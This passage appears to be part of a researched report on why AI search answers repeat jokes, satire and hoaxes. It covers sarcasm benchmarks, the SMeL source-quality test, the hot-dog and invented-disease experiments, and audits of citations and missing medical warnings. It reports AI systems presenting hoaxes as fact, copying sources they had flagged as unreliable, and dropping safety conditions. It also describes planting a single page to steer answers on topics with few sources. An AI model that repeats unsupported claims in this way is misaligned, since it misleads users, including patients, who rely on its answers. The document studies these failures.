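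One of the group's examples shows the risk of removing tone. A Reddit user wrote a mocking defence of "Glorious Best Buy" and its computer for "only $1999.99", and the rewriting program turned this into a flat statement of the price. That is harmless if the price was right, but the same rewriting would turn the comment about bassoons and cakes into something like "Low-pitched sound causes sponge cakes to sink", which is more convincing than the joke.

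### Sarcasm or plain falsehood

These experiments don't include false passages written in a plain tone, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the sarcasm. A model that reads 1947 in one passage and 1932 in the next may pick the wrong year whatever the tone.

The neutral rewrites are the closest substitute for the missing comparison, because they present the same false facts without the mockery. Accuracy on the distorted sets hardly changed after the rewriting, so the sarcasm seems neither to have misled the models much nor to have helped them reject the false facts. Sarcasm would have been an unreliable sign of falsehood anyway, because in the set with hand-placed passages, about half of the sarcastic ones were accurate.

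Ordinary joke posts could be easier or harder for a model to recognise than these passages. They are often absurd, and a model may have learned enough about cooking to reject glue, but it can't use common sense to work out when a bridge opened. However, the clues to a joke may be in the surrounding text, as with the bassoon comment, and be lost when the post is cut. The sarcasm in a rewritten passage is in the wording and survives cutting, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of that loss.

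The sarcasm was also artificial. Crowdworkers rated samples of the rewritten text, which covered sarcasm and ten other tones and emotions, at 3.2 out of 5 for conveying the intended emotion and 3.4 for realism. These scores are respectable, but real comic writers may be funnier and much better at hiding that they are joking.

### Newer tests of sarcasm and satire

Llama2 dates from 2023, and newer models do much better with sarcasm when asked to look for it. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into categories that included sarcasm, praise and criticism. The best of the cheap models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of the posts, far more than the model behind early ChatGPT. Some small models that people can run on their own computers still did poorly. Llama 3.2 3B matched the label on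 only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts.

Those near-perfect scores probably overstate the best models' ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post received a reference label only if they and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on it. Haman checked the labels himself and says the results apply to clear cases. A deadpan joke that divided the three models would be left out of the set, and one that fooled all three would be labelled sincere unless he caught it.

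Models do worse on dialogue that people wrote. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 690 lines from television shows. The models had to say which of seven types of sarcasm, if any, occurred in each line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 57.1%. With the prompt that gave its best overall score, it correctly identified only 33% of deadpan lines, which is discouraging even though naming a type of sarcasm is harder than noticing sarcasm. Human agreement on deadpan lines was only 55%, so people may not be able to identify them reliably from the words alone either.

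*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler task of deciding whether a text was sarcastic, using political debates, tweets and television dialogue. Results were measured with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed sarcasm and false alarms and gives sarcastic and sincere text equal weight. Random guesses on a balanced set would score around 50. GPT-4o averaged 67.75. Their system of several GPT-4o agents, which looked up labelled examples of sarcastic and sincere text before deciding, averaged 77.74.

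Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always help. It lowered GPT-4o's score to 55.67 in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, but *Sarc7* reports that it improved the accuracy of all five models tested.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which covers sentences that mix languages, suggests how reasoning can go wrong. When one model reasoned about sentences it had first classified correctly, it changed 330 from factual to satirical and only 45 from satirical to factual. In one case, it took the strong optimism of a sentence about imagining many applications for a revolutionary invention as a sign of satire.

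False alarms matter because sincere posts presumably far outnumber jokes. Suppose one retrieved passage in a hundred is a joke, and a detector catches 90% of the jokes but also flags 9% of the sincere passages. The 9% is about the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet found sarcasm in non-sarcastic lines in its best run on the television dialogue. Out of 10,000 passages, the detector would flag 90 jokes and 891 sincere passages. An engine that discarded everything flagged would lose about ten sincere passages for every joke it avoided, including some of the first-hand tips that search companies want from forums.

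### Models that know a source is bad and use it anyway

Someone who asks why a cake sank doesn't tell the model to watch for sarcasm. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) came closer to this situation in *The SMeL Test*, where they asked models ordinary factual questions about documents of very different quality. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, Reddit, fan fiction and other sources, and each came with a web address. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that models couldn't already know the answers.

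In one example, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a mother in a fan fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. A sensible reader looking for the budget would ignore the story.

In the hardest task, the model received one untrustworthy document and 15 irrelevant ones. It was instructed to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if it had no reliable information. Every model got this wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the dubious claim in nearly every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best by a wide margin.

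Models did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure. They could also rank the sources sensibly when the researchers asked them to. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that the models recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying the documents they are given. This matches the real cases, in which the worst answers often came from data voids. A model usually follows a good source over a bad one, but tends to repeat the bad one when it has nothing else.

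Bigger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made fewer mistakes on all the tasks, but they sometimes warned against a source in their reasoning and then copied from it. Every model trusted the Reddit-style documents more than the other unreliable ones. Some trust is reasonable, since many Reddit users know what they are talking about, but it makes models more likely to repeat a joke that looks like a tip.

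Ahdritz and Kleiman also checked that their results didn't depend on artificial documents. They took 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted contradictory trivial details, such as the colour of a person's shirt. Models generally did worse on these pairs, probably because fake news imitates the style of real news much more closely than fan fiction imitates an encyclopedia. Satire like the Onion's also closely imitates the style of real news.

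The test used fiction and conspiracy theories rather than jokes, and the AI companies have since replaced the models involved. Google's products also do more than pass documents to a model. Ahdritz and Kleiman noted that in July 2025 Google was still withholding AI Overviews for the glue and rocks questions. That prevents an overview from repeating the jokes, but it isn't evidence that the model now recognises them.

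None of these experiments uses a real joke thread and a practical question. A researcher could ask a model why a cake sank, giving it first the bassoon comment alone, then the comment with the thread's title, then the replies as well. If the bad advice disappeared once the title was included, the problem would be how the engine cut up the page. If the model still gave that advice when it had the whole thread, the problem would be the model itself. A matching set of odd but sincere baking tips would show how much good advice the model also rejected.

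### The hot-dog champion

Tests on live systems, by contrast, cover the whole product, including the search, but nobody outside the company sees what the model receives. An invented name also makes an answer's source easier to trace. If the name exists on only one page, an answer that contains it must have come from that page, directly or through a copy. Investigators of the Cwmbran roundabout story could not be this certain, because several sites had published it.

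In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other names were invented or belonged to colleagues who had agreed to take part. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

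According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were fooled by the invented page, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Claude may have judged the page unreliable, or its search may have missed it, and a live test can't distinguish between the two.

Germain wrote another ranking, of invented traffic police who are good with hula hoops. During the Scientific American interview, host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for it, and Google's overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops and reduced accidents. This is better evidence than a screenshot because a second person got the answer while recording.

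Both subjects were data voids. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate. Germain advised people to trust AI more on subjects such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree.

Katie Notopoulos, who had eaten the glue pizza in 2024, published a competing article naming herself champion, but the AI kept naming Germain. He thought the main reason was that other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, in which he told readers the claim was false. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it fits the glue case, where articles about the answer helped bring it back.

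The hot-dog page is only partly comparable to a joke. Most people would laugh at it, but Germain wrote it to test whether AI systems would treat it as fact, and it lacked the laughing replies and comic username that surround a joke on a forum. His result shows that one unsupported page can become the answer when nothing contradicts it, but not how a model would treat a joke about pizza when thousands of sincere recipes are also available.

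The more direct lesson is about deliberate deception. Germain also found answers about a medical product that came from a company's fake study, and financial answers from sponsored content. The people behind such pages want to be believed and have no reason to leave clues, so a model that recognised every joke would be no better protected against them.

### Two diseases that do not exist

A neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic made up Kyloren syndrome in 2017 for a parody paper intended to expose flaws in scientific publishing. The name comes from the Star Wars character Kylo Ren. Seven years later, Neuroskeptic found Google's AI Overview describing the syndrome as a real condition that mothers pass to their children through mutations in mitochondrial DNA. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition* reports that the overview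 cited the parody as its source.

Other services did better with the same joke. ChatGPT's search noted that the syndrome appeared "in a satirical context within a parody article". Perplexity did not cite the paper, although it digressed into Kylo Ren's possible psychological problems. An ordinary Google search in 2024 also showed immediately that the paper was satire, according to The Decoder.

This case is closer to an ordinary joke than the hot-dog page was, because Neuroskeptic was writing for people, without answer engines in mind. "I'd honestly have thought twice about doing the hoax," the writer said afterwards. It is unclear how much of the overview came from the joke, because The Decoder calls all of the medical information made up without separating what the parody contained from what Google's model may have added. Real mitochondrial diseases do pass from mother to child, so the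 model could have added that detail itself.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to test AI. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) describing it as an eye complaint supposedly caused by blue light from screens. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

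The preprints contained many clues that they were invented. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up". But a passage on symptoms and blue light could be the best match for a question about sore eyes without containing any of these clues. Context stripping would explain the answers well, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the models may have received the admission and ignored it, or may have relied on the blog posts.

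Osmanovic Thunström mainly wanted to show students how web pages end up in the data that companies use to train their models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she starts her explanation with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that supplies much of this data. But the timing suggests that Copilot, at least, found the posts more directly, possibly through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Copilot was describing the disease within weeks or a few months of the first posts, and companies usually take months to train and release a model.

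Users could also reach bixonimania without knowing its name. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the models first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, which existed only in her team's posts, only after she had ruled out the usual, well-documented causes and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A patient whose symptoms don't fit a common diagnosis could get the same answer, and is also the person most likely to welcome an obscure diagnosis.

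Several AI systems began to give corrected answers after Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026, so publicity seems to have helped in this case. Germain thought that coverage of his hot-dog ranking had the opposite effect. Most forum jokes will get no publicity of either kind.

The invented research fooled some people as well as chatbots. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited it and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition, which suggests that its authors had not read what they were citing. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the disease look more real to the models. Before the journal retracted the paper, an answer engine looking for a source could have linked to a peer-reviewed article that contained none of the original jokes.

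## Audits of which sources answers cite and whether they match them

Tests with invented diseases and hot-dog contests show that answer engines can repeat a hoax, but the testers picked subjects on which an engine was likely to fail. Auditors instead collect large numbers of searches, run them on a live service, save the answers and examine the pages they cite.

Audits of AI Overviews seem to contradict one another, but most of their findings can be true together because the teams ran different searches and measured the answers against different things. The cited pages fail to support either a ninth or a third of what the overviews state, depending on the audit. Some researchers conclude that overviews cite better sources than those in ordinary search results, and others conclude that they cite worse ones.

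### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches in spring 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. Because the searches came from Google's list of trending queries, just over half were about sport and another 15% about entertainment. Only 74 of the overviews were about health and 71 about food and drink. The results are therefore a better guide to answers about basketball and the Oscars than to answers to the kind of household question that produced the glue advice.

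The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to break each overview into single factual claims. An overview about the American football draft became 13 claims, including one for the dates and host city and one for each of several broadcasters. The researchers then downloaded the text of the cited pages and gave it to the model with the claims, and the model gave each claim one of five labels.

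| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Cited pages conflict | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
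| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that count as unsupported.

The confusing label "omitted" means that the source omits the claim, so the overview contains something extra. In the cake example, the label would apply to the invented step of resting the batter overnight, but not to the advice to cut the baking powder without the line about altitude. The 7.0% is therefore not the rate at which overviews drop warnings, which the study does not report.

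Of the overviews that the researchers could check, 41.9% had support for every claim. At the other end, 2.7% had support for fewer than half their claims, and 64 overviews had support for none. The average overview contained about 13 claims. If all of them had exactly 13 and the errors fell at random, far fewer would be free of errors:

$$0.89^{13}\approx 0.22$$

The real share is almost double that, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews. Differences in length account for some of the clustering, and so does the weather, as explained below.

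Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98. The model had been too generous in the other two. It was less reliable at the earlier step of extracting facts from the overviews. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed 273 facts, or about one in six, so those facts were never checked.

Other features of the method also raise the 11.0% figure. In Google's Climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because people were asking for the forecast. Google takes temperatures and rain chances from a live feed, but the researchers often saved the cited weather pages hours or days later, when a correct temperature no longer matched the page. Questions about school closures during storms had the same problem.

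Social media caused a bigger gap. The researchers did not download pages from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, Threads, TikTok, X or YouTube, which often require a login and try to keep automated readers out. If an overview took a tip from a Reddit thread, the model had no thread to compare it with and could label the tip "Omitted". Xu and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. They found 5,658 claims labelled "Incorrect" or "Omitted" in overviews that cited at least one social media page. If the unread pages supported every one of those claims, the number of unsupported claims would fall from 10,816 to 5,158:

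$$\frac{10{,}816-5{,}658}{98{,}020}\approx 5.3\%$$

That is the most generous assumption possible, so the missing pages could bring the rate down to 5.3% but no lower.

### Why other counts come out higher

In 2026 The New York Times published the AI company Oumi's analysis of overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis found cited pages supported 67% of statements. The other third lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found.

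The checking methods account for part of the difference. Oumi used its own program, HallOumi, which is stricter than human judges. When Agnoli and colleagues had people check a sample of 100 statements from health overviews, they judged 67% to be supported, compared with 54% for HallOumi. Even after correcting for this strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that only 56.7% of statements in their audit were supported, but its health questions were much longer and harder than trending searches. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it didn't support it.

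The Times also reported that one overview answer in ten was wrong, a figure repeated in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). The rate of unsupported statements can be much higher, because an overview can give the right date for a festival but link to pages that don't mention the date.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four early answer engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. Some of the difference between that figure and Xu and colleagues' 89% is probably progress, but the two studies used different engines, questions and checkers, so the gap doesn't measure how much citations have improved.

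A citation can also name the wrong publication. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools could find and cite news content. It reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that the tools usually answered when they should have declined, and that the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools made up links. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee that the company's tool would cite the publisher accurately.

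*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports an overall error rate of 60% for the tools in that test, and 94% for Grok. In an earlier Tow Center test, ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong about the source of a quotation in 146 of 200 attempts. Both tests used a demanding task and models that the companies have since replaced, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary search today produces a false citation.

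The Tow Center also found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, which matters more for jokes than the error rates do. The rocks answer linked to a copy of the Onion's satire. Checking whether the cited page supported the claim would not have caught the problem, because a copy supports a claim just as well as the original does.

Many of the pages that AI tools cite may already have passed through a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Those pages aren't necessarily wrong, and the audit didn't check them for jokes. But if a chatbot had written the list of baking secrets that included the bassoon tip, an overview citing the list would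 be the second AI rewrite of the joke.

### Whether overviews cite worse sources

Xu and colleagues also examined which pages Google cited, and here their main findings favour Google. User-generated content made up 14.2% of the citations in overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results for the same searches. YouTube accounted for 5.5% of overview citations, Facebook and Instagram for about 3.7% each, and Reddit for 0.87%.

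The sites in the overviews were also more credible than those on the first page of results. The researchers used a score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings of news sites by experts and members of the public. Reuters gets 1, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Within each search, the overview's sources averaged 0.728 and the first page's averaged 0.618.

Other researchers reached different conclusions. According to Agnoli and colleagues, *Who Gets Cited in Google AI Overviews?*, a 2026 paper by Nick Hagar and Nicholas Diakopoulos, shows that overviews rely more on user-generated content than ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that overviews were less likely than ordinary results to use government and educational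 sites. When they asked what each US Congress member and election runner-up was known for, a slightly larger share of the rated sources was questionable in overviews than in ordinary results.

| Audit | Searches | What the overview was up against | Result for the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries | All links on the first page | More credible (0.728 against 0.618) |
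| Xu and colleagues | The same | The first three links | Less credible (0.736 against 0.753) |
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 general queries in up to 243 countries | Ordinary results | Less credible |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about US politicians | Ordinary results | More questionable sources (11.4% against 10.6%) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 general queries | Ordinary results | Fewer social media and forum links (8.5% against 13.4%) |

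The first two rows use the same overviews and the same credibility score, but whether the overview or Google's search results score higher depends on how many results are counted. Google's first result scored 0.777 on average, clearly above the overview. The first five results scored about the same as the overview, which scored higher only when the researchers counted ten or more links.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the first page. Xu and colleagues recorded 241,710 links for 7,562 searches, or about 32 per page. A page of Google results has about nine or ten ordinary links, so most of the 32 presumably came from boxes of videos, social media posts and other extras. Comparing an overview's eight chosen sources with everything on such a page makes the overview look better than it should. Including the extras also helps explain why user-generated content made up half of the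 first page in this audit, while social media and forums made up only 13.4% of the ordinary results that Huang and colleagues collected.

The first three results are the fairer comparison for someone who would otherwise have clicked one of the top links, and the overview is slightly worse than those. The comparison is still imperfect because Xu and colleagues averaged all of an overview's sources, while Grossman and colleagues note that an overview displays three automatically and keeps the rest behind a button.

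The choice of baseline also affects how independent an overview seems to be of ordinary search. In the data of Xu and colleagues, about 70% of the sites in an overview appeared somewhere on the full first page, but only 31.5% appeared in the top five links. Grossman and colleagues compared exact pages instead of sites, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of pages that two lists share by the number of different pages in both lists together:

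$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average similarity between overviews and ordinary results was 0.18. That is slightly lower than the similarity of two lists of nine pages with three in common, which contain 15 different pages and so score 3/15, or 0.20.

Xu and colleagues suggest that Aral and colleagues got a different result on credibility because they used a cruder measure. Aral and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sites, and merged its medium and low grades. The ratings also covered only about a fifth of the links. Sites such as a recipe site or a plumber's blog have no rating, so they didn't affect the result.

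The measure can't be the whole explanation, though. When Xu and colleagues repeated their full-page comparison with ratings from the same organisation, the overviews still scored higher. They found no significant difference with another measure, which estimates a news site's reliability from the links between sites.

The choice of searches probably matters at least as much. A trending query about last night's match brings up video clips and fan posts on the first page, while the overview can draw on newspapers' match reports. Aral and colleagues took most of their queries from older collections of general questions, which may bring up fewer clips and newspaper articles. In the politicians test, the overview and the ordinary results differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which is weak support for a general rule.

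The overall figure of 14.2% also hides large differences between subjects. User-generated content supplied 10.7% of the citations in health overviews and 11.2% in sport, but 18.7% in food and drink and 27.4% in cars. Because the overall figure comes mostly from sport and entertainment, it understates how much overviews rely on user-generated content for advice about food and cars, the subjects of the best-known cases (glue and blinker fluid). The samples are small, however, with only 186 citations about cars.

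Hagar and Diakopoulos may therefore be right about their searches and Xu and colleagues about theirs. Almost any overview will seem selective compared with a first page of 32 links, half of them from social media. It is much harder for an overview to compare well with a page of ten links, mostly from established publishers.

Two teams disagree about whether overviews favour popular websites. Aral and colleagues found that overviews link more often to the 1,000 busiest sites and less often to obscure ones, and they worry about small publishers. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse. A top-1,000 site was the first source in 40.0% of overviews but the first ordinary result for 52.7% of the same searches. The gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points when they counted all the sources instead of just the first. The teams used different popularity rankings, and one searched from 243 countries while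 the other ran most of its searches from New Jersey.

### How much of this is Reddit

Reddit's 0.87% of citations sounds negligible, and Huang and colleagues' figure for Reddit sounds much bigger. In their audit, overviews cited it for 7% of searches. But the two figures are close to each other. An overview has about eight citations, so a site with 0.87% of all citations could appear in up to 7% of overviews:

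$$\frac{0.0087\times 61{,}046}{7{,}583}\approx 0.07$$

If Huang and colleagues' 7% is a share of all searches, including those that produced no overview, about 12% of the overviews in their sample cited Reddit.

They found Reddit in the ordinary results for 42% of searches. People who read the links come across Reddit far more often than people who read the overviews, but they see the thread's title and can open it. Huang and colleagues also found that AI summaries used less of the material from the social media and forum pages they cited than from other sources. That should reduce the influence of forums as a whole, but one sentence in a summary may be enough to pass on a joke.

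The wording of a search can also lead an overview to use poor material. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam spent a week in January 2026 collecting results for searches about vapour trails and 15-minute cities. Some searches were neutral, and others were ones a conspiracy theorist might make. A 15-minute city is a plan to put shops and services within easy reach of people's homes, which some people believe is a plot to control them. The overviews rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory about vapour trails, an old subject with many debunkings online. However, 12.5% of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

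A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article about their work, that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This matching is the problem, because someone who types "15 minute city segregation" has already chosen the words that one group of websites uses, as did the people who searched for the health benefits of running with scissors.

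A shortage of good pages doesn't always lead to a false answer. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré on places with little local journalism. For searches such as one for a county's crime statistics, she found that the overviews were shorter and vaguer than usual and relied on large databases. That is a more sensible way to handle a data void than relying on the only page that seems to fit. But people rarely joke about county crime statistics, so there may have been no joke for the engine to use.

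### What claim checking misses

In December 2025, on the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues ran a trending search that asked which of them had won. The fight had not yet happened, but Google's overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited made that claim, and that source was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

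Xu and colleagues' method would have caught this error, but for the wrong reason. It doesn't check Facebook, so it would have found no support for Paul's victory and probably labeled the claim "Omitted", as if the model had made the result up. If another cited page had said the fight hadn't happened yet, the label might have been "Incorrect".

If the researchers found a way to read Facebook, the claim would gain a source, because the post states that Paul won. The checker might then rate the claim "Clear", or at worst "Ambiguous" because the pages disagree. Either rating would raise the overview's score, even though its answer would still be wrong.

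The same thing could happen throughout the study. Many jokes are posted on the unread sites, which include Reddit, the source of the glue joke. To calculate the 5.3%, Xu and colleagues assume that the unread pages support the claims, and they treat that support as a good result. This makes sense for a sincere post about a football transfer, but when the post is a comedian's joke, support from the page means that Google has repeated the joke as fact. The 5,658 claims may include inventions, sound information from videos, and a few jokes that Google copied faithfully, but the published figures don't separate them.

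Facebook's settings would not have kept the satirical post out of the overview. The site blocks Google-Extended, but that control doesn't apply to AI Overviews. Websites use it to keep their pages out of Gemini's answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited Facebook in Grossman and colleagues' main set of searches.

Reading more pages would not solve the problem, because a check that compares claims with their sources passes any joke the source contains, such as the advice on deep sounds in the cake answer. Even a perfect checker that read every page on the internet would approve the claims about Chuck Wendig's imaginary cat and the advice to eat rocks, including its attribution to geologists at Berkeley.

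Support and truth are separate properties, and all four combinations of them occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited page supports it** | An ordinary good answer | A joke, hoax or honest mistake repeated accurately |
| **The cited page does not support it** | A correct fact with the wrong link | An invention or a misreading |

Claim checking tests whether the cited page supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The 11.0% therefore includes some harmless facts with bad links and leaves out every joke that the model repeated correctly from a page the checker could read.

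The "Ambiguous" label offers some protection, because the checker can apply it when an overview cites both a joke and a serious page that contradicts it. The glue claim could have received that label only if another cited recipe had included a warning against putting glue in sauce, which cooks don't usually write. In a data void, there may be no second page to contradict the joke.

Credibility scores fill only part of the gap. A low score for the Onion would flag its article about geologists, but a score applies to a whole site, so it can't separate jokes from serious posts. Facebook's score of 0.407 covers both hospitals and comedians, and the Guardian's good reputation extends to its sarcastic column on nuclear war. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of an overview's sources had little to do with how well they supported its claims.

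Media Bias/Fact Check has a separate category for satirical sites, but Aral and colleagues merged it with questionable and conspiracy sites. They then left the merged group out of their comparison of political leanings, partly because it lumped the Onion together with misinformation. The group made up less than 0.5% of the data, which suggests overviews seldom cite well-known satirical sites, but the figure doesn't measure how often they cite copies, forum jokes or the Facebook account that called the fight for Paul.

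The checkers can also miss a false impression created by true statements. One overview that Kasianenko and colleagues collected included the claim that control is "where critics focus their backlash" against 15-minute cities. Critics do focus on it, so the sentence would pass, even though it treats a conspiracy theory as a reasonable objection.

People who know a source are more likely to notice when an answer misreads it. A study of AI news answers that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in 2025 includes an answer that treated satire as fact and credited it to a broadcaster. If the broadcaster had carried the satire, software comparing the texts would find that both the words and the name matched, but someone who worked there would recognise the show. The union's guide to errors in AI news answers, which CJR summarises, also includes missing context and opinion presented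 as fact, which are hard to find by checking one claim at a time. Hagar told CJR that an AI model "flattens everything into just one equal plane of source material", and a claim checker also treats sources largely alike.

Even a team of careful human readers might find few jokes in a general audit. Suppose that one overview in 10,000 repeats a joke as fact. The chance that a random sample of 7,583 overviews contains none is

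$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{7{,}583}\approx 0.47$$

So an audit of that size would miss the problem almost half the time. Yet at the same rate, if each of Google's 2.5 billion monthly users saw one overview a month, 250,000 people would see a joke each month.

Overviews also change when the same search is repeated. Grossman and colleagues ran the same searches twice and compared the lists of sources, giving more weight to those near the top. On their scale, where 1 means identical lists, ordinary results scored 0.86 and overviews 0.69. After trivial edits to the searches, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the scores were 0.74 and 0.49. An audit that saves only one answer per search can therefore record a sensible overview and miss a joke shown to someone else a minute later.

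It would be more efficient to start with Reddit, where the jokes are. By Xu and colleagues' figures, their overviews cite Reddit about 530 times, which is few enough for two people to open every thread, read the title and replies, and count how many posters were joking.

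## Studies of missing warnings and conditions

Opening every Reddit thread that overviews cite would turn up some jokes, but not the warnings that overviews had left out of serious pages. Suppose a hospital's website has this sentence about Quelladol, an invented painkiller:

> Adults can take one tablet every four hours, up to four tablets in 24 hours, unless they have kidney disease.

An overview shortens it:

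> Adults can take one Quelladol tablet every four hours.

Someone who followed the overview day and night would take six tablets in 24 hours, two more than the limit, and someone with kidney disease would take a drug they should avoid. Yet the overview would pass a claim check, as the baking-powder advice did even though it left out the altitude.

Researchers have counted how often answers tell people to see a doctor, checked answers against lists of points doctors expected, and compared summaries with their sources. Each method misses things that another would catch.

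### How often overviews advise seeing a doctor

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy through Google on 8 and 9 April 2025. They took 1,037 of the questions from a public collection of Bing searches. The other 471 were neutral, "safe" and "unsafe" versions of 157 yes-or-no questions. Google showed an overview for 84% of the questions and a featured snippet for 32.5%.

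The researchers then read the answers for safeguard cues, meaning advice to consult a health professional. They coded a cue as explicit if the answer called this necessary or important, as in "it's crucial to consult", and as implicit if it only mentioned this as an option. Two people did the coding, and their agreement on a trial set of 30 answers was 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

9% of the overviews had an explicit cue and 2% had an implicit one. The other 89.4% had no cue, and 92.8% of the featured snippets also had none.

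Many of the questions didn't need a cue, so those figures aren't failure rates. A parent who asks how long baby acne lasts doesn't need to be told to call a doctor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which questions should get a cue. Explicit cues appeared in 13% to 21% of overviews for the reworded yes-or-no questions, many of which asked outright whether something was safe. They appeared in no more than 9% for any of the ordinary question types. Even 21% seems low for questions about what a pregnant woman can safely eat or take.

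A cue is also a poor substitute for a condition. One overview in the audit told pregnant women that they could eat ice cream if it was pasteurised and contained no raw egg. Readers need to know both conditions, but neither counts as a cue. An overview that left them out and ended with "ask your midwife" would be counted as having one.

### Google's own disclaimer

Google adds a standard warning to health answers, but readers may never see it. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a February 2026 Guardian report, says the warning appears only after the reader presses "Show more", and then at the very end in smaller, lighter type. The warning tells readers to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted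 it to be the first thing people see, ideally in type as large as the rest.

Google didn't deny any of this. A spokesperson replied that, besides the disclaimer, overviews "frequently mention seeking medical attention" in their own text "when appropriate". "Frequently" is hard to reconcile with the 11% that Hu and colleagues found, at least for baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. But Google decides what counts as "appropriate", and the overviews may have changed in the ten months between those searches and the reply.

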